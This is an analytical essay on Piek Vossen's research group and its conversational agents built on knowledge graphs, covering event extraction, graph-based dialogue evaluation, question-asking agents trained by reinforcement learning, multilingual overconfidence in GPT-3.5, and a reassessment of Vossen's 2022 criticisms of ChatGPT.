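Researchers outside Vossen's group now routinely give this job to large language models. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026) describes a system that reads a whole conversation at once, extracts triples that may depend on several turns, and links each triple to the turn it came from. *GAAMA* (2026) presents a memory for AI agents that also keeps every turn word for word, so that anyone can check a fact against the original sentence. Shbita and Li at IBM are working on replies that users can trace back to such a graph, and call their results preliminary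 in *Transparent Traceable Deterministic Agentic Memory via Knowledge Graphs* (2026).

Working out what words refer to was still difficult in 2025. *Towards Structured Knowledge* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 captured detailed relationships in trade agreements but handled references poorly, and trade agreements are much tidier than conversation.

*Coaching Diabetes Patients by Conversational AI through Event-centric Knowledge Graphs* (Vossen, June 2026) presents a system that uses GPT-3.5 to find activities and symptoms in each turn of a conversation, with the earlier turns as context. The system stores events in a graph instead of simple links between a person and a thing. If a patient named Jan mentions frequent thirst, the graph gets an entry for the thirst, with Jan as the person experiencing it, a date, a frequency and Jan's concern about it. If the coach asks when this happens and Jan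 says "morning", that detail belongs with the same entry.

Deciding what counts as the same event is now the main difficulty, and Vossen calls it unsolved. When a patient called Ali says he has been needing more insulin, the model records it as an activity, then records it again after the coach replies, although nothing new has happened. Placing events in time is also hard. Of 2,376 time expressions in the test conversations, only 19 named a point such as "today", while 1,019 were vague, like "sometimes". GPT-4 generated the conversations, so real patients may well be harder to follow. The slides list evaluation as remaining work.

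### Judging a conversation by its graph

If a conversation produces a graph, researchers can measure the graph to judge how the conversation went. Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier (2022) tried this in *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* as an alternative to comparing each reply with a model answer, a method that penalises good but unexpected replies.

Some of their measures are easy to interpret. The number of claims per turn shows how much the program recorded. The ratio of mentions to claims rises when speakers keep repeating the same fact, and it rose steeply when the chatbot Blenderbot talked to Leolani and kept saying that it had a dog. The ratio of perspectives to claims shows how many views the graph contains on each fact. Other measures describe the shape of the graph, such as the average number of links per item, or its sparseness (how few of the possible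 links exist).

The researchers tested 62 measures and kept 24. They applied the measures to six conversations between students and Leolani, two between chatbots and one set of dialogues from the television series *Friends*. The students also rated the robot's replies from 1 to 5, and the average overall rating was 2.73.

Báez Santamaría and colleagues conclude that their method matches human judgement better than USR, an automatic score of how well each reply fits what came before. For six of the nine ratings, a graph measure had a higher correlation than USR. But the highest correlation in the comparison was 0.194, between sparseness and the overall rating, which would account for about 4% of the variation. With 24 measures, nine ratings and six conversations, a few correlations of that size could easily occur by chance.

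The transcripts show a more basic problem, which is that the graph can grow even when an exchange makes no sense. At one point Leolani asked a student, "Has thomas own object?", and the student answered, "I own object", which the program can turn into a claim. The students also knew in advance which kinds of sentence the program could parse. Because no conflicts arose, the study couldn't test how the design handles disagreement.

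The measures seem more useful for finding faults in a conversation, such as repetition, than for grading it. Others have since taken up the general approach. In *SKG-Eval* (2026), a language model builds a graph turn by turn, keeps denials, and marks whether a property can have only one value. That last label could reveal the conflict between Karla's two birthplaces.

### A demonstration for lifestyle support

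The Centre has also used such a graph to give advice. At its 2024 conference in Malmö, Chen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues demonstrated a system that talks to users, stores their needs and preferences in a knowledge graph, and reasons over the graph to adapt its support (*Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change*, 2024). Vossen was not among the eight authors, who came from TNO and five universities, but Báez Santamaría was the link to his laboratory.

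Suppose a user says that they like running and later mentions a painful knee. A system that reasons over an up-to-date graph can stop suggesting runs, and can cite the remark about the knee if the user asks why. Chen and colleagues' three-page paper showed how the parts of such a system fit together, but it isn't evidence that people follow such advice or become healthier.

In his 2026 slides, Vossen recommends that a graph of this kind also store the reasons for a patient's choices. In one example, a patient knows that Moroccan sweets are high in sugar but eats them because the tradition brings joy. A system that records only the sweets will repeat advice that the patient has already considered and rejected.

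### Does the graph explain the reply?

A graph shows what the system recorded, but it explains a reply only if the system used the graph to produce that reply. Otherwise, pointing to a triple isn't a faithful explanation in the 2020 agenda's sense.

The early Leolani passes this test fairly well. Its program found patterns in the graph, chose one and turned it into English by rule, so a developer could trace a question back to the sentence that prompted it. But when the program had picked a question at random, nothing in the graph could show why it asked that one.

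The group's newer systems are harder to judge. *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction Enabling Monitoring of Functioning* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier, 2024) describes a diary agent that questions patients. The agent first checks whether planned events took place, then asks what else has happened since the last conversation, and finally asks about the future. To avoid endless questions, it uses configurable thresholds for how many events it needs for a period and how much detail it needs about each one. If the graph contains a lunch but not what the patient ate, the agent can ask about the food.

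But a large language model puts the question into words, using the conversation so far and the relevant facts from the graph. The missing food explains why the agent asked about lunch, but not a remark the model adds on its own or a detail it takes from the conversation that isn't in the graph. Vossen and colleagues reasonably expect the graph to lower the risk of hallucination, but they hadn't yet tested the agent.

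One could test whether the model uses the graph by changing a fact in it, keeping the conversation the same, and seeing whether the reply changes. If the graph says that the lunch never happened and the agent still asks how the food was, the model is relying on the conversation instead. An explanation based on the graph would then be wrong, even if it looked convincing.

The extraction step has a similar gap. With the hand-written grammar, a developer could see which rule had produced a triple. When a language model extracts the triple, people can check it against the original sentence and correct it, but they can't see why the model chose it. The group gave up some transparency to handle ordinary speech, which was probably the right choice, since the grammar could handle only simple sentences.

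*A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents* (Baier, Santamaría and Vossen, 2025) makes a more careful claim, calling the graph an "explainable and controllable long-term memory". A memory can be explainable even if the replies aren't. Vossen evidently wants more than an explainable memory, because the last item in the conclusions of the 2026 slides is "Responses by the agent and not by the LLM".

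### Is a record of claims a model of a mind?

van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, stress that theory of mind means reasoning about things one can't observe. The three researchers, who include Vossen's co-applicant Verbrugge, object to treating this ability as one component that a designer adds to a robot, and their examples include the earlier work by Brian Scassellati that Leolani builds on. Keeping track of someone's beliefs is feasible, they argue, but knowing how to use them is also part of theory of mind, and that is harder.

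By this definition, Leolani has only part of what a theory of mind requires. It stores the observable part, which is what people say. A person may say something out of politeness, as a joke or to deceive, and the graph will still record it as that person's view. The graph is more useful than a plain list of facts because it can record that two people disagree without the program having to decide who is right. But that isn't enough for a theory of mind, since a court transcript does the same.

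Suppose Lenka and Bram both tell the robot that a party is on Thursday. After Lenka leaves, Bram says it has moved to Friday. A person would realise that Lenka still believes the old date and will turn up on the wrong day. Leolani's graph could contain everything needed to work this out, since the 2019 version recorded who was present on each occasion. But the robot would not reach this conclusion through any of the "thoughts" that Vossen and colleagues listed that year, so it would have no reason to warn her.

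## What does Vossen say language models lack, and how has the group responded?

Vossen's public comments on large language models mostly date from the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He complained that the models didn't understand the world, could only react, and kept no index of the facts they had read. Two PhD students in his group worked on related problems. Selene Báez Santamaría built agents that look for gaps in their own knowledge, and Lea Krause measured how sure a language model sounds when it is wrong.

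### What Vossen said

In *Professor Piek Vossen* (de Jong, 2022), an interview for VU Amsterdam's magazine, Vossen called ChatGPT "a kind of parrot". He said its answers were ingenious, but the text was "not about anything", and a six-year-old was still smarter. He admitted that such texts fooled even him in his own field, and he feared that people might turn away from the internet if they could no longer trust what they read. The headline quotes him as calling ChatGPT "a waste of time", but that phrase doesn't appear in the interview itself.

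Vossen also had practical objections to ChatGPT. He called it "not open AI at all" because he couldn't download it and use it in other software. That is a complaint about reuse, and being able to reuse a system doesn't mean being able to see how it reaches an answer. He also said that ChatGPT took a lot of computing power and that nobody was discussing the environmental effects. He expected it to be obsolete within five years because language and people would have changed.

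Van Harmelen, also at the Centre, was more impressed. He recalled being "dumbfounded" by ChatGPT and said he had given up forecasting since its release, according to VU Amsterdam's *The Open AI party is over, for now* (2025).

Vossen was milder in VU Amsterdam's *Never Write Again?*, an undated podcast, probably from 2023. He explained that a language model learns from millions of sentences like "I woke up this morning and made a ..." that "sandwich" and "smoothie" can fill the same place. It learns which words behave alike, but it doesn't index the facts in those sentences. When asked for a fact, it generates something that fits everything it has read but may be false. Vossen therefore trusted it more with summaries, where the user supplies the information. His group's later systems rely on the same distinction when they give a language model facts from a graph.

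He didn't think a ban in education would work, since teachers can't watch students all the time and shouldn't want to. But he thought teachers could no longer just grade the essay a student hands in. They would have to decide what the assignment was meant to test and perhaps add an oral exam. Students needed to learn what the tools could do and where they went wrong.

Vossen, who trained as a classical linguist, conceded that machine learning analyses text much better than any grammar and dictionary that linguists write by hand. This is slightly at odds with Leolani's hand-written grammar, though that grammar did well on simple sentences.

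Vossen seems to have made no comparable public statement from 2024 to 2026, so it isn't clear which of these views he still holds. But his June 2026 slides on diabetes coaching show that he still wants the agent, not the language model, to determine the response.

### Agents that ask for what they don't know

Báez Santamaría's work is the most direct answer to the complaint that these systems only react, although it began in 2017, long before ChatGPT. In *What if AI has a True Purpose?*, a Hybrid Society podcast from around 2025, she described the "scientific crisis" that ChatGPT caused halfway through her research. After several sessions, she and her supervisor decided to ask harder questions. They reasoned that OpenAI might well get a chatbot to admit that it didn't know something, but wasn't necessarily working on how an agent should choose the best question to ask in a given situation.

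In *Knowledge-centered conversational agents with a drive to learn*, Báez Santamaría (2024) gives the example of Lupe, a diabetes patient who tells an agent that she went swimming with friends and that it was great. A week earlier, she had reported swimming alone and feeling neutral about it. The agent compares the two entries in its conversation graph and identifies missing information, such as how often she swims and whether being with friends made her enjoy it more. It then asks whether she prefers doing activities with friends or alone.

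To choose between such questions, Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen (2024), in *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Each turn works as follows:

1. The program calculates one measure of its graph, such as the number of triples.
2. It runs eight kinds of search, for patterns such as gaps, conflicts and overlaps.
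3. It picks a kind of pattern, then a particular case, using what it has learned about types of entity such as "person" or "city".
4. The user's answer goes into the graph, and the program calculates the measure again. The relative change is the reward.

For example, if the graph grows from 4,000 to 4,040 triples, the reward should be 0.01. Nobody has to rate the conversation. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of eight measures.

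| Measure | What it stands for | Did learning stabilise? |
|---|---|---|
| Total triples | Volume | Yes |
| Average number of links per item | Interconnectedness | Yes |
| Links divided by the square of the number of items | Cohesion | Yes |
| Average shortest path between items | Specificity | Yes |
| Average number of items per type | Spread | Yes |
| Claims per triple | Completeness | No |
| Perspectives per claim | Diversity | No |
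| Conflicts per claim | Correctness | No |

Users would care most about the three that failed. Even if the last one worked, it wouldn't measure truth, because a graph contains no conflicts when everybody repeats the same mistake.

The "users" were databases of facts about Harry Potter characters, one complete and the others with deliberate flaws. The agent and the users exchanged triples instead of sentences, so errors in understanding language couldn't affect the results. The researchers trained the agent on only eight conversations of 20 turns each, and repeated this three times.

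The agents developed different habits. The one rewarded for links per item tended to mention a known fact, such as Ginny's red hair, to find out whether the user agreed. It also judged whether it trusted the user. The agent rewarded for total triples avoided such judgements and asked for more facts. All the agents received lower rewards with the flawed users.

It's less clear that any of them got better at its own goal. After a ten-turn test conversation, the five graphs differed little in size, with between 4,076 and 4,222 triples, and the agent rewarded for total triples didn't have the most. The agent rewarded for links per item scored lowest on that measure. The printed reward formula may help explain this, because it divides the old value by the new one, so an agent would lose points for growth, though that could be a misprint. Either way, Baez Santamaria and colleagues are right to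 call the study a proof of concept.

On the Hybrid Society podcast, Báez Santamaría said that an agent with diversity as its goal asked different sources repetitive questions. She was presumably thinking of other experiments, since diversity was one of the measures that failed to stabilise in the 2024 study. She also said that the agent produces only information that someone has given it. This is true of the design but too strong for a working system. The group's own tests of fact extraction show how often a program can misread a sentence and store something the speaker never said.

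### Confidently wrong in six languages

Krause studies how language models sound equally sure whatever they say, a fault that Vossen's parrot remark only hints at. For *Confidently Wrong* (2023), Krause, Tufa and colleagues, including Vossen, put 1,000 trivia questions to a version of GPT-3.5 in six languages. They translated the questions by machine, and native speakers corrected the translations. One annotator per language then judged whether each answer was right and whether it expressed any doubt.

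| Language | Correct (%) | Confident in tone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.05 | 99.00 |
| German | 77.65 | 99.00 |
| Dutch | 73.61 | 99.29 |
| Spanish | 69.99 | 97.87 |
| Hindi | 12.98 | 100.00 |
| Amharic | 0.53 | 27.75 |

Confidence was low in Amharic because the other 72% of the answers were unintelligible, not because they expressed doubt. The Hindi result is more worrying, because a Hindi speaker got coherent, confident answers of which about seven in eight were wrong, and nothing in the wording indicated this.

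The researchers compared correctness with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely an answer is according to the model's own probabilities. The two were weakly to moderately correlated in every language except Hindi (0.23 in English, for example). The probabilities therefore held some usable information about the model's errors, but its answers hardly ever expressed it.

Some of the model's failure in Hindi was a problem of language more than knowledge. It answered about 19% of the Hindi questions in English, and 44% of those answers were correct. But it may have switched to English on easier questions, so these figures don't show how much it knew but couldn't express in Hindi.

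The problem also appears in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied six families of models in more than 100 languages and found that confidence matched accuracy less well outside English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied five languages and found in all of them a high risk that users would rely too much on confident answers. Phrases such as "I think" also carry different weight in different languages, so translating an English hedge isn't enough. New measurements are needed to show how far the models of late 2026 have improved.

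Krause's thesis, *Contextualising Conversational AI* (2025), which Vossen supervised, addresses three problems: uncertainty, how a system handles personal perspectives, and how it keeps track of context. Krause argues that context should be a basic part of the design instead of an optional extra. Krause also found that multilingual datasets often keep an English-speaking view of the world. The 2023 experiment arguably has this problem too, because it tested Hindi and Amharic with trivia originally written in English.

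### What Grice's maxims add

The philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people expect each other to follow in a cooperative conversation. A contribution should be informative enough but not too informative (quantity), true and based on evidence (quality), relevant (relation) and clear (manner). *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024) reviews 78 papers from 1990 to 2024 that use these maxims to build or judge language technology.

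The survey is useful because it separates faults that a single quality score would combine, though it contains no new experiment. If Lupe asks whether she can swim today and gets five correct paragraphs about exercise, the reply is true but breaks the maxim of quantity. Several studies in the survey found that ChatGPT broke this maxim in particular, and Vossen also complained in the podcast that it is long-winded.

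The maxim of quality requires evidence as well as truth, so a lucky guess stated confidently violates it. By this standard, even some of GPT-3.5's correct answers were faulty, and a system that keeps its sources has an advantage that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

Grice's main subject, though, was what people mean without saying it, and language models were already better at understanding this than the agent with the explicit memory. Báez Santamaría acknowledged that if somebody next to a bottle of water says "I'm really thirsty", her agent stores the thirst but doesn't conclude that they want the water. A 2023 study by Hu and colleagues, included in the survey, found that the best language models matched people's accuracy on a range of tests of this kind of understanding, though they had trouble when a situation involved breaking social norms.

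In their survey, Krause and Vossen acknowledge that the maxims have limits. People don't always cooperate, and sometimes they argue or deceive. Cultures differ in what they regard as polite or sufficiently informative, and most of the research comes from English-speaking or Western settings. Krause and Vossen suggest involving the people a system affects in its design.

### What "responsible" means in this work

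The 2020 agenda used "responsible" for a broad set of ethical and legal questions. The group's work covers a narrower set: who controls the goal of a conversation, whether the system conveys its actual level of confidence, and whether it keeps differing views separate instead of blending them into one answer. None of these publications defines "responsible" this way, but the description fits the group's work fairly well.

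The designer sets the goal to suit the application, and the agent only chooses the questions. On the podcast, Báez Santamaría said that a diabetes agent should aim for complete knowledge of the patient's preferences, while one that supports a debate on public spending should look for people who disagree. A quick confirmation is enough for choosing the plates for a dinner.

A project called "Who is in control?" was meant to take this further. The vacancy, VU Amsterdam's *PostDoc in Hybrid Intelligence*, is for a researcher to help develop "guardrails to control conversational AI", with medical advice as the example. The researcher would combine a language model with a knowledge graph, reason over the graph to list the most critical gaps and conflicts, and use reinforcement learning to decide which to raise. This is the 2024 method with a language model added. The advertisement describes only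 a plan. It also only partly answers the question in the project's title, because somebody has to define the "optimal state of the knowledge" that the agent works towards, and the advertisement doesn't specify whether the patient has any say in it.

Respecting differing views is harder in medicine than in a chat about films. Báez Santamaría's agent treats everything as an opinion and leaves the conclusion to the user, which Catholijn Jonker, also on the podcast, saw as the link to hybrid intelligence. But if one person tells the agent that insulin is optional and another says it isn't, a neutral report of both views could be dangerous. Báez Santamaría accepted that a diabetes agent would need built-in rules, such as requiring a clinician to approve treatment. That agent would no longer treat all claims equally, and the people who write its rules would carry much of the responsibility.

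Tests of harm and misuse are largely missing. Baez Santamaria and colleagues warn in their ethics statement about privacy and monitoring, "particularly with vulnerable groups", but the experiment didn't examine either. The reward makes the privacy problem worse. It encourages the agent to keep asking questions by giving it points for every new fact, and it includes no penalty for intrusive questions. Jonker also warned that a record of who said what could increase distrust between people who are already close to a fight, and wanted a human moderator present.

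Researchers could test these risks by checking whether the agent stops when a patient declines to answer, or what happens when someone deliberately gives false information about another person. They should also test deletion. Báez Santamaría said that people can have their information removed from the graph, which is an advantage over a neural network, but in a combined system a language model or its provider may hold copies.

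### The 2022 claims in late 2026

Vossen's claims about the abilities of language models have held up poorly. In *Toen de papegaai begon te denken* ("When the parrot began to think"), Mols (2025) describes how chatbots went from being "parrots" to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within three years. A six-year-old is not smarter than such a system in any sense relevant to Vossen's comparison.

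"No understanding of the world" can still mean that a model's words have no connection to experience of the things they describe, and a medal in mathematics doesn't settle whether that is true. But Vossen used the claim to explain why ChatGPT was nothing more than an ingenious parrot, and it failed as a guide to what such systems would be able to do.

The claim that language models "can only react" has a similar problem. They now work as agents that plan, ask questions and carry on for hours after a single instruction. They still start from a goal a person gave them, but so do Báez Santamaría's agents. She replied on the podcast that her agent asks questions because it has found gaps in its memory, whereas a chatbot asks because the user told it to be curious. That was a real difference. It is an open question, which the group could test, whether her agent asks better questions than a current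 language model with the same conversation history.

Vossen was right that the ChatGPT of 2022 would soon be obsolete, and it took much less than five years. OpenAI had scheduled the model that Krause and colleagues tested for retirement in January 2024. But developers replaced the old models with better ones of the same general kind, so this didn't show that the approach was a dead end. Vossen gave no figures to support his remark on energy. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing power, but whether that is wasteful depends on what people get in return, and they get far more now than in 2022. The complaint that nobody talks about the energy use is out of date.

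Vossen's objection about openness was fair, and it mattered for the *Confidently Wrong* study. OpenAI was withdrawing the model, so other researchers would be unable to repeat the experiment on it. Anyone can now download and keep strong open-weight models, which answers the objection as Vossen put it but doesn't give him a system he can inspect. Krause and colleagues couldn't find out whether GPT-3.5's training data included any Amharic, and downloading the weights wouldn't have told them unless the developer also disclosed the data.

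Vossen's criticism that language models lack an index of facts has held up best. A model can now search the web or a database and cite what it finds, which helps a great deal, but an answer from its weights alone still comes without a record of where it was learned, however capable the model is. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing where the idea came from, but checking whether Lupe said in March that she prefers swimming with friends requires a record of what she said.
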